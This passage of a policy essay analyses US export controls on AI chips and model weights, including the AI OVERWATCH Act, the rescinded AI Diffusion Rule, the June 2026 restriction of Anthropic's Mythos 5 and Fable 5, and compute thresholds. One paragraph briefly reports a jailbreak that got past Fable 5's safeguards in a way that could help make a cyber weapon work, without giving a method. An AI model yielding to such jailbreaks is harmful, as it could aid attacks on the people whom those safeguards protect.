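The procedure matters more to a small group of senators, such as those who first backed Sanders's resolutions on arms for Israel. If S. 4456 became law as written, a senator who objected to an H200 licence would have no right to such a vote. The administration and its allies in the Senate could then let the 30 days pass without anyone having to take a public position.

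S. 4456 is stricter than the AECA in one respect. Its notice provisions contain no emergency waiver, so the Commerce Department would have to wait out the notice period for every covered chip. Khawam notes that the ban on the fastest chips also has no waiver, which he finds defensible because it is difficult to imagine an emergency in which the United States would need to send advanced AI chips to China, Russia or Iran.

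### The ban on the fastest chips

A ban shifts the burden of winning votes from a sale's opponents to the President. Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to stop a licensed H200 sale that the President favours, but the President would have to persuade both houses to change the law before selling a Blackwell chip while it was banned. The ban therefore works like a requirement for a joint resolution of approval.

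S. 4456 sets no end date for the ban, but it would eventually let the executive branch change which chips fall under it. Starting 24 months after the Victory Strategy, the Commerce Department could alter the technical limits for both covered and restricted chips. Any change would require a majority vote of an interagency committee, 30 days' consultation with Congress and an updated strategy, and it could not harm national security. Under the AECA, by contrast, only Congress can raise the dollar thresholds.

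The December text shortens the ban to at least 18 months for chips of Blackwell's calibre, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). If the period began when the President signed the bill in December 2026, it would end in June 2028, about seven months before Trump's term does. Under S. 4456, the limits could not have changed until at least 24 months after the strategy, close to the end of his term or later. The shorter period could let this administration license Blackwell chips, although by then they would no longer be Nvidia's newest.

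Khawam would rather extend the review to the fastest chips than ban them. He thinks a ban reflects the threat as Congress sees it at one moment and tends to stay in force after the reasons for it have gone. A review can adapt, and it lets the executive quietly drop a proposed export after learning that Congress objects. This is a good argument against a permanent ban but a much weaker one against a ban that lasts 18 months. Khawam also acknowledges a serious weakness of review, which is that it protects Congress's interests only if the executive is willing to treat Congress's objections as legitimate.

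### Whose decision is it?

Sacks opposed the House bill, sharing a social media post that described it as an attack on presidential authority and adding "Correct." This is a weak legal claim, because Congress gave the President his power over exports and has often limited it. For instance, section 40 of the AECA bans arms exports to countries that sponsor terrorism, unless the President tells Congress that a particular export is essential to national security.

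President Ford's 1976 objections would give little ground for opposing a ban on Blackwell chips, because such a ban is a general law. The review of H200 licences is closer to what he objected to, because it involves Congress in individual decisions, though its use of a joint resolution does meet his complaint about procedure.

Sacks's objection is stronger on practical grounds. The administration has used chip exports as a bargaining tool in trade talks, banning or allowing them as relations with Beijing changed. If every licence had to wait 30 days, and some chips needed a new law, the President could offer China less at short notice. People who think chip controls should never be part of a trade deal, including many in Congress, will see this as a reason to pass the bill.

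Mast makes the military case, accusing Huang of "fighting to sell millions of advanced AI chips to Chinese military companies" and naming Alibaba and Tencent. His remark came after about a dozen conservative influencers had attacked the bill within two days, in strikingly similar language. Some said it would let Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, "greenlight" chip sales to China. This was wrong, because the review would let Congress stop a licence but not grant one. Nobody has established who paid for the campaign, if anyone did, and Nvidia has not confirmed any connection to it.

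Nvidia had a commercial reason to oppose the bill, which would close a market worth tens of billions of dollars to its newest chips. Huang has long argued for looser controls and publicly opposed the House bill. By December 2026 the company seemed to have less to lose. According to Faisal, it had stopped selling licensed H200s to China and told investors not to expect revenue from the country, although less advanced chips had brought in $2.4 billion there in the previous quarter. At the hearing, Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill and challenged Huang for now claiming to support it. Huang replied that he did not recall the comment.

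Companies that build models have different interests. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared selling AI chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who would use those chips, so it too stands to gain from its position, though that doesn't make the security argument wrong. None of this debate was about exporting the models themselves, and S. 4456 does not cover model weights.

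### Would an informal stage develop?

Khawam doubts that the informal review and holds that accompany arms sales would develop for chips. The AI OVERWATCH Act has no informal stage, and he thinks writing one into law would probably do more harm than good, because informal review depends on being voluntary and confidential. It also needs an executive that wants to cooperate, but Congress designed this bill to restrain an administration that disagrees with the bill's purpose.

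Khawam warns that without early talks, Congress would have to either let exports go ahead before properly examining them or block them on incomplete information. S. 4456 would partly solve this by giving the committees the application and the analysis behind each certification, which is much more than an arms notice usually contains. But 30 days is a short time for a few staff members to find out whether a Chinese cloud company has military customers, and the bill would not let them extend the review if the department was slow to answer their questions.

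The executive would also have less reason to offer Congress early talks. Confidentiality protects relations with friendly arms buyers, but few people in Washington would worry about embarrassing a Chinese company such as Alibaba. The administration might want to keep a dispute over chips quiet during trade talks with Beijing, but it could do so by delaying the application.

The history of arms sales gives some reason to be less pessimistic than Khawam. The Pentagon first promised early notice in 1976, when Congress was threatening stricter rules, and the Commerce Department could have a similar motive if the 18-month ban became law. As the ban neared its end, officials who wanted to sell Blackwell chips would have to worry that Congress might extend it, and they could try to prevent an extension by showing the committees their plans early.

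## What counts as exporting an AI model, and who must approve it?

As of December 2026, an American company can send a frontier model to most foreign customers without a licence, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would not change this. The Commerce Department has written one general rule requiring licences for model weights, but never enforced it. In June 2026 it also restricted two models for 18 days.

### Five ways a model can reach a foreign user

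An arms sale has a foreign buyer, a shipment and a contract with a price. Most ways a model reaches a foreign user lack at least one of these.

| Route | Who receives it | What they get | Can the developer take it back? | Contract and price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending the weights to a customer | A known company or government | A full copy | No, unless the customer agrees to delete it | One contract, possibly a large one |
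| Installing the weights in a data centre abroad | The developer itself, or a cloud company working with it | A copy on machines that the developer controls | Yes, unless someone has copied it | A hosting contract, for which the developer usually pays |
| Selling access over the internet | Every subscriber | The model's answers, but not its weights | Yes, at once | Many contracts, mostly small |
| Publishing the weights | Anyone | A full copy | No | No sale and no price |
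| Showing the weights to a foreign employee | One person, who may work in California | A look at the file, or a chance to copy it | The access, but not what the person has learned | An employment contract |

Of the ways to export a model, sending the weights to a customer is the most like an arms sale. The customer can then run as many copies of the model as it has chips for, so it gets something more like a weapons factory than a weapon. That makes the Arms Export Control Act's rule for manufacturing abroad a closer precedent than its rule for arms sales. The manufacturing rule requires notice to Congress whatever the dollar value.

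A dollar threshold would work badly for weights stored in a foreign data centre. The developer pays for the machines, so the contract price reflects their cost rather than what the model can do. The main danger is that a thief or the host government will copy the weights, and a small contract does not make that less likely.

A developer that sells access to a model keeps the weights and can cut off any customer. But it cannot take back answers the model has already given, and a rival can collect enough of them to train an imitation, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of distilling its models. Selling access can therefore transfer part of a model's ability even if the developer never releases the weights.

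Showing weights to an employee may not look like an export at all. But under the Commerce Department's regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. An Indian engineer in San Francisco can thus receive an export to India without leaving the office. (Lawful permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreigners for this purpose.)

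### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Commerce Department announced its general rule on weights on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security titled it *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, but most people call it the AI Diffusion Rule. Much of it dealt with chips, and it also added an entry for weights, numbered 4E091, to the department's list of controlled items.

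The entry covered closed-weight models (those whose developers have not published the weights) trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker. It also covered some models trained outside the United States on chips made with American technology.

According to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, the licence requirement applied worldwide, with an exception for companies headquartered in a group of allied and partner countries. The group had 18 foreign members, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. It was narrower than the group that gets the AECA's easier terms for arms, leaving out Israel and the NATO member Poland.

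Suppose an American developer had trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It could have sent the weights to a Japanese carmaker under the exception, if it met the conditions. It would have needed a licence to send them to an Indian bank. But it could have published them on the internet without a licence, and the carmaker, the bank and the Chinese army could all have downloaded them.

The AI Diffusion Rule had the seemingly perverse effect of controlling a private transfer to one customer more strictly than a release to everyone. The Commerce Department's export regulations generally do not apply to software and technology that anyone can obtain, partly out of respect for free speech, and the rule kept that exemption.

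The rule also tried to deal with companies that rent out computing power. A Chinese developer could rent an American cloud company's chips, train a model on them and transfer the weights to China. The department had no clear power over the rental, which it had long treated as a service and not an export. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* explains that the rule avoided this problem by presuming that certain cloud services would end in an unlicensed export of weights covered by 4E091.

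Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). The administration said the rule had "stifled American innovation". It did not formally remove the text until 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) noted that the rule "has never been enforced". Morrison Foerster found it unclear which parts of the rule were still valid during the 18 months in between. The November rule kept a few provisions on chips but deleted 4E091.

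### What still needs a licence in December 2026

With 4E091 gone, the Commerce Department's export control list has no entry for model weights, so a model doesn't need an export licence merely because it is powerful or took a lot of computing to train.

Some of the department's rules apply to any American technology, listed or not, depending on who will use it and how. For example, a developer needs a licence if it knows that unpublished weights are going to a military intelligence agency in China or Russia, or to a programme for weapons of mass destruction. It also needs one to send them to many of the foreign organisations on the Entity List, which names those the department considers a security risk. Embargoes on countries such as Iran and North Korea also apply. But a developer selling weights to a Brazilian company with no known military ties would not normally need permission from anyone.

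In May 2025 the department added a policy statement about training large models for dangerous uses. According to Akin Gump, the statement concerns the chips and other commodities used in that training. It does not restore controls on finished weights.

The government has done more about rented chips. Under the November 2026 rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if they know the data centre will supply companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, with more than 12 million TPP, the power of about 760 H200s. Data centres that already supplied that much had 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Because the licence requirement applies mostly to the chips themselves, the department did not have to claim that renting them out is an export.

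Congress may settle that point by statute. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Neither that act nor the defence bill's licence requirement for rented chips would clearly cover an ordinary subscription to a model. The House bill applies to technology that is already controlled, and the department had just taken weights off its list.

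### The 18-day restriction on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The Commerce Department can still require a licence for a particular model without changing its published rules. It does this with an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in confidence that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, with no public comment period. Anthropic received such a letter on 12 June 2026. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

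The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. David Sacks, by then the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both sides had shown Fable 5's safeguards failing in a way that could help make a cyber weapon work. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic disputed the problem's seriousness in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said it had seen the technique find only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

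The department's legal power to do this is also doubtful. The letter cited a rule on military intelligence users in countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter itself covered every foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees. It also treated use of the models as an export, although a user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights.

*Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes a strong case against the department on this point. In 2016 the department explained that a foreigner's "potential access" to technology does not count as releasing it, because nothing has yet been revealed. It has also long treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations. The best reply is that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities through its answers. But the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as a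 deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct its source code. The possibility of distillation should not count for more than the possibility of recovering source code.

Rozenshtein also considers the argument that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology. If a model gives a foreign user the information needed to build a controlled hacking tool, that answer could be an export even though the weights have stayed in the United States. This theory is more plausible, but it supports controlling only the dangerous answers. It would justify cutting off all foreign users only if the developer could not reliably block those answers, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether it could.

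The department never had to defend its position in full. In late June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and institutions, as The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reported. An export control would not normally affect American organisations, but this one had in effect become a licence requirement for them, because Anthropic had switched the models off for everyone and probably also because many of these organisations employ foreigners.

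On 30 June the department lifted the remaining restrictions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, among other commitments, according to DW. He also announced that a licence was "no longer required" for exports or deemed exports of the two models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. That wording leaves the department free to argue later that access is an export. Legion Legaltech had sued over the letter on 23 June, but the department's withdrawal of the letter may have left the court little to decide.

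The government restricted another release that month without using export law. The News International's *White House restricts OpenAI's GPT 5.6 model release plans* (2026) reported that the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners because of the model's hacking abilities, and that OpenAI agreed. About 20 organisations got access at first. According to Steptoe, a law firm, the list was secret and nobody could apply to join it. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of arrangement to become "the long-term default".

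### Without a licence, Congress has nothing to review

If a developer can send its model's weights to Brazil without a licence, there is no official decision to notify Congress about, as there is with an arms sale. Copying the AECA's procedure into a law about AI models would therefore achieve nothing by itself. Congress would first have to require a licence or some other approval, to which it could attach a review.

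The events of June suggest that a temporary licence requirement would not be enough. Suppose the department had already been required to notify Congress 30 days before licensing the export of a frontier model. The letter of 12 June would not have triggered this duty, because it only restricted exports. The partial approval in late June might have. But the department could have avoided the wait by withdrawing the licence requirement, as it did on 30 June, which allowed both models to be exported without a licence.

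Section 38(f) of the AECA requires the President to give the committees 30 days' notice before removing an item from the US Munitions List. A law on AI models would need a similar rule. Otherwise, an administration that expected opposition to a licence could avoid review by removing the licence requirement.

The request to OpenAI would be even harder to review because it was not a licence, a rule or an order, and OpenAI could in theory have refused. Congress could require the executive to report such requests, but there would be no licence for it to disapprove.

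### The case for licensing weights

The main argument for requiring a licence is that nobody can undo the export of weights. An air force that buys American fighters needs spare parts and technicians for decades, so Washington can still put pressure on it after delivery. But a company with a copy of the weights needs only chips and electricity to run the model. It can remove the model's safeguards, pass the file on or have it stolen, and the developer may never find out. As Khawam points out, developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. A licence requirement lets the government examine the recipient and refuse the export before it happens.

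Licensing would do less to prevent theft than its supporters sometimes imply, because thieves would bypass the licensing process. It could still help indirectly, since the government could require good security as a condition of installing weights in a foreign data centre and refuse licences for places where the local authorities might seize the machines.

Controlling weights would also be less legally novel than controlling access. Loveless, an export lawyer, notes in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and sees a frontier model as the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. Rozenshtein thinks weights fit existing law best because they are the technology itself.

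Anthropic said in its statement on the June letter that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Dario Amodei had called for this power days before the letter arrived. Rozenshtein likewise concludes that Congress must set standards and a procedure if the government is going to switch models on and off.

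### The case against

Opponents can point out that a foreign buyer refused an American model may be able to download a Chinese one. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers publish the weights of strong models, and American licensing cannot stop anyone from using them. How much this matters depends on how far ahead the best American models are. If a refused buyer can get an equally good model free, an American company loses a sale and the refusal protects nobody. If the published models are a year behind, the refusal delays the buyer by about a year, which could matter a lot for a model that is good at finding software flaws.

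Exempting published weights, as the AI Diffusion Rule did, strengthens this objection. Publishing weights makes them available to the most people and cannot be reversed, yet it would be the only way to transfer them that never required a licence. The government would be vetting a developer's paying customers while anyone could download an equally capable published model.

Industry groups worry about losing customers' trust as well as individual sales. In September 2026 the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, led a letter warning Congress that even "the impression of deepening U.S. government control" over American technology does harm, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The letter concerned a bill on tracking chips, and its signatories had an obvious interest in selling more of them. But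 foreign users of Fable 5 had already lost the model overnight because of a dispute they had no part in, and a bank in Frankfurt would be sensible to consider that when choosing a supplier.

A licence requirement for weights alone would mostly affect a developer's foreign employees, because users who reach a model over the internet never receive its weights. Rozenshtein warns that it could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government, and in the long run make it harder for American companies to hire foreign talent. The department could avoid much of this by exempting vetted employees, though foreign spies would then try to pass the vetting.

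### Are weights speech?

The constitutional objection comes from an earlier dispute over encryption. In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export encryption software, even for an academic who wanted to post source code online. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed with him that source code is a form of expression and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional restraint on speech before publication. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government then loosened its rules, so the decision never became firm precedent.

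Weights are harder to classify as speech than source code. Programmers write source code and read each other's, while training produces weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody can read as an argument or an explanation. But researchers publish weights so that others can study and build on their work, which is much of what Bernstein wanted to do with his code. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way. That seems wise, since a court could otherwise strike down the system years after companies and allies had come to rely on it.

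When American courts allow the government to license speech at all, they usually require clear standards, a quick decision and prompt access to a judge. These requirements would make a congressional review harder to design, at least for publication. A 30-day review would keep a researcher from publishing for another month after the Commerce Department had found no reason to object. If Congress then blocked the licence by joint resolution, it would forbid a particular publication by law, possibly without applying any standard that a judge could check. The objection is much weaker for private sales of weights to foreign companies, because the developer is supplying a product to one customer and does not want to publish it.

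## How would a compute threshold behave differently from a dollar threshold?

A dollar threshold depends on the price of each sale, while a compute threshold depends on how much computation was used to train the model. Suppose an American developer sold the weights of its best model to a Brazilian bank for $300,000. That is far below every dollar threshold in the AECA. But if training the model had taken 2 × 10^26 operations, a compute threshold of 10^26 would require notice whatever the bank paid. It would require notice again for the next customer, and for a copy that the developer gave away. Conversely, a foreign ministry might pay $60 million for an old model trained with 10^24 operations. That sale would exceed the $50 million threshold for ordinary defence articles, but the model would fall below the compute threshold.

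Price gives some indication of the quantity sold, but training compute doesn't. Quantity matters for missiles, because an army can fire each one only once, but much less for model weights, because a customer can copy them. The bigger drawback of a compute threshold is the number of notices it would generate. A developer that sent weights to 400 foreign companies would generate 400 notices, mostly about harmless buyers, unless Congress limited the review to certain destinations, as the AI OVERWATCH Act does for chips.

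Like a compute threshold, the AECA's development-cost test for major defense equipment depends on the product. But the test only determines which price threshold applies, and Congress need not be notified of an order priced below that threshold. A compute threshold would apply whether or not the export had a price.

### Estimating training compute

The usual estimate for a language model is:

**C ≈ 6 × N × D**

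C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes two, because the model multiplies each parameter by another number and adds the result to a running total. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

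Suppose a developer trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens. The estimated training compute is 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13), or 9.9 × 10^25 operations, just below a threshold of 10^26. Another trillion tokens would raise the total to 1.02 × 10^26, above the threshold, though few users could tell the two versions apart.

For example, Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25, which matches the figure Meta published.

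The estimate can be wrong for two reasons. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count towards N. If a model has 2 trillion parameters but uses 500 billion at a time, putting the full 2 trillion into the formula gives four times the correct figure. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. Producing those attempts takes a lot of computing.

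A second method estimates compute from the chips. An H200 can do about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and a large training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At this rate, 30,000 H200s would take about 97 days to do 10^26 operations. An inspector could compare this estimate with the one from the formula, and a large gap would need explaining.

The inspector would also need to know the bit length of the numbers the chips were processing. An H200 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the same 30,000 chips might finish in about 49 days. TPP, the measure for chips, corrects for this by multiplying speed by bit length, but training compute is a plain count of operations, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one.

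### Who knows the figure

The price of an arms sale appears in the contract, so buyer and seller both know it. Often only the developer knows a model's training compute. A customer who receives the weights can count the parameters, but the file may not record how many tokens the model was trained on. A cloud company that rents out the chips knows how long they ran but may not know which model they were training.

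A compute threshold depends much more on outside checks than a dollar threshold does, because a seller who understates a price loses money, while a developer who understates training compute loses nothing.

Informed outsiders can misjudge how much compute a model took by a wide margin. In a LessWrong discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov recalled estimating that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations. After Anthropic published new information in December 2026, Nesov concluded that some of them had probably used less than 10^26, so the earlier estimate would have put those models on the wrong side of the threshold.

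A government would need the developer's records to check the figure properly. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company keep a database of all its computing jobs, including the chip-hours and type of chip each one used. They designed the database to verify a slowdown in AI development, but it would also help to establish how much computing went into a particular model. They concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version, but argue that with further measures auditors could keep the error to about 6 per cent. For a threshold of 10^26, that would leave doubt only about models between roughly 0.94 × 10^26 and 1.06 × 10^26.

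Some of this may happen voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company divides its computing among different uses, and the company plans to give outside evaluators inside access to check such figures. A company-wide breakdown doesn't show the total for one model, but evaluators with that access could presumably find it.

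The Commerce Department could also demand training records with each licence application. But a developer that estimated its model's training compute at just below the threshold would not apply, so the department would need power to inspect models for which nobody had sought a licence. Arms sales have a similar gap, since Congress receives no formal notice of a sale that officials have priced at $13 million. However, the executive branch conducts or licenses those sales, so it can see the contract.

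### How the two thresholds age

Inflation slowly makes a fixed dollar threshold catch smaller and smaller sales in real terms, and the effect always works in that direction. A compute threshold is subject to two much faster trends that work in opposite directions.

As training runs grow, more models cross a compute threshold. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year. These totals include research and the cost of serving customers, so single training runs may have grown more slowly, but the companies can afford larger ones.

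Better training methods, meanwhile, let developers reach the same ability with less computing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured how quickly this happens. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability and assumed a simple relationship:

**ability = k × ln(training compute) + b**

Here k measures how much ability a model gains from more computing, and b measures how good the training methods are. To estimate k, they compared larger and smaller models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because Meta used the same methods throughout a generation. The average estimate was 0.168. They then found that b had been rising by 0.297 a year among the best models. The computing needed for a fixed level of ability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

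The table applies this to an ability that takes 10^26 operations today, and it includes both ends of the range that Ho and colleagues consider possible.

| Yearly fall in the computing needed | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (low end) | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Sixfold (central estimate) | 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Fiftyfold (high end) | 10^26 | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 |

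The range is very wide because the result depends on which Llama generation k is taken from. The first two generations give a four- or fivefold fall each year, and the third gives a twentyfold fall, which Ho and colleagues distrust. They also had to assume that methods improve at the same rate for small and large training runs. Sixfold is therefore a rough figure, but even a threefold fall would bring the compute needed for the ability in the table well below 10^26 within a year.

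By the same estimates, the best models have been gaining about 0.55 units of ability a year, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With training compute held constant, better methods alone would add about 0.3 a year. The strongest model exempt under a fixed compute threshold would therefore improve a little more than half as fast as the strongest model overall. If the two started level, the exempt model would be about 11 months behind the frontier after two years.

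Congress can adjust a dollar threshold for inflation without reconsidering its purpose, but the right adjustment to a compute threshold depends on what the threshold is for. If Congress wanted to review every model able to help someone attack a power grid, the threshold would have to fall as training methods improved. If it wanted to review only frontier models, the threshold might have to rise as training runs grew. A threshold fixed at 10^26 operations could eventually cover large models that are no longer at the frontier while missing smaller ones that are just as dangerous.

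### Anthropic's models and the 10^26 threshold

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations. Many had used "considerably less". Kaplan (2026) adds in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates have typically been too high. The figures include reinforcement learning as well as initial training, according to a clarification that backslashN cites.

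A notification threshold of 10^26 operations, the figure used in the AI Diffusion Rule, would therefore have missed most of the models that a leading developer released in 2026. A foreign company could have bought the weights of a model that was the best in the world at some tasks without Congress being notified.

The threshold might still have caught the models that worried the government most. Nesov reads Anthropic's statement as consistent with Mythos and Fable, the two models the Commerce Department restricted in June, having used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov guesses that the original Fable 5 used 3 × 10^26, and also estimates that methods adopted since then get about three times as much out of each operation. If both guesses are right, a developer could now match that model with about 10^26 operations, which is at the threshold. A total improvement of sixfold would reduce that to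 5 × 10^25, well below it. Nesov had just revised an earlier guess substantially, so the exact numbers are not very reliable, but further progress in methods would have the same effect from any plausible starting point.

Anthropic is only one developer, and others may rely more on very large training runs. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company with more of it can run more experiments and find better methods sooner. But a threshold on training compute measures only the compute used to train one model, not the compute spent on experiments that made its training more efficient.

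Congress could set the threshold lower. At 10^25, it would cover more of the Claude models, though Kaplan's figures aren't enough to determine how many. It would also cover models no better than Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone has been able to download since July 2024, so reviewing private sales of them would protect very little.

Kaplan's article is mainly about a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers set themselves limits based partly on it. A loss threshold would account for improvements in pretraining methods better than a compute threshold, because these improvements lower the loss even when training compute stays the same. But as Kaplan points out, pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn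 to write code and solve scientific problems.

### Getting below the threshold

A buyer can avoid a dollar threshold by splitting an order into several contracts. A developer would find it harder to avoid a compute threshold by splitting a training run if the law adds the parts together. California's law on frontier models, Senate Bill 53, does this by counting the original run and any later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), reinforcement learning or other material change, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A developer that stopped at 9 × 10^25 operations and later added 2 × 10^25 would have a total of 1.1 × 10^26 operations.

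The developer could sell the weights after 9 × 10^25 operations, below the threshold, and leave the remaining training to the foreign buyer. With about 6,000 H200s, the buyer could finish that training in a little over three months, and the American government would have no licence application to review. A buyer that wanted only a particular skill, such as finding flaws in software, could need far less compute. Export controls on chips would be the main obstacle for the buyer.

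Distillation is a bigger problem. Suppose a developer spends 3 × 10^26 operations on a large model and then uses its answers to train a small one, with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens. By the formula, training the small model takes 6 × 10^24 operations, a fiftieth as much. The small model will usually be weaker, but it may keep most of the skill a particular buyer wants. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their calculation because much of these models' ability may come from computing used elsewhere. A legislature could count some of the large model's training compute towards the small one, but it would have to decide how much.

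A buyer can also get more out of a model by using more computing when it runs. On Ho and colleagues' scale, OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 1.77 and o1, an early reasoning model that works through problems at length before answering, scores 2.28. That gap is almost as large as a year's progress at the frontier. Some of it comes from extra training and some from the longer time o1 spends on each question. Training compute does not rise when a buyer lets the model work for longer or runs 10,000 copies of it at once, so a sale of the same weights would fall on the same side of a compute threshold whether the buyer was a company with 100 chips or a government with 100,000.

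Officials could investigate a suspicious series of small contracts, but they would find it much harder to object to a developer that stayed below a compute threshold by training efficiently. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, 10^26 operations on H200s would cost about $140 million, so a developer that used half as much compute would save about $70 million. Every developer wants to save that money whether or not there is a threshold, so a rule against deliberate avoidance would not apply.

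### Compute thresholds already in law

The European Union and several American states already use training compute to decide which models or developers to regulate. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), New York and Illinois have followed California with laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reports. The table compares the European law with California's and with the version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on changes that would bring it closer to California's law.

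| Law | Compute threshold | Other tests | How it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | The European Commission can also designate a model for other reasons, such as its abilities or number of users | The Commission can amend the threshold, unless the European Parliament or the member states object |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26, including later training | The heaviest duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million | The legislature decides, after yearly advice from a state agency |
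| New York, RAISE Act (June 2025 text) | More than 10^26 | Computing for the model cost more than $100 million; distilled models count above $5 million | The legislature decides |

In Europe, passing the threshold creates only a presumption that a model poses the large-scale risks the law covers. A company whose model passes 10^25 must notify the Commission within two weeks, but it can contest the presumption. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines also address some ways of avoiding the threshold. They count compute used to generate synthetic training data, and they treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a developer if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

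California combines a threshold for the model with one for the company. In July 2025 an Assembly committee added a revenue test of $100 million to avoid overburdening small start-ups, and by September the figure was $500 million. A revenue test makes sense for a law that requires companies to write long safety plans, but it would be a poor fit for exports because a small company's weights are as easy to copy as a large company's.

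Some legislators have returned to dollar thresholds. A Michigan bill has no compute threshold and would instead cover companies that spent at least $100 million over the past year and put at least $5 million into one model, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. Like the development cost of a weapon, these amounts don't depend on the price of a sale. They are easier to audit than a count of operations, because companies already keep accounts. But a fixed spending threshold would also become outdated, because inflation would push models over it while cheaper chips and better methods pulled them below it.

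California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to advise the legislature each year on whether to change the law's definitions, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the department must consider whether a developer can find out before training that the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Training compute does well on the first two criteria, since a developer has to plan a large run in advance, but less well on the third.

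The department has a difficult decision to make, and Kaplan's disclosure came only four weeks before its deadline. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on putting the law into effect, had listed which companies to cover among the choices that would shape how California manages AI risks for years. The governor's office is already looking beyond the largest developers, and its November proposals include baseline standards for all AI companies (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If "all" is meant literally, those standards would not depend on training compute.

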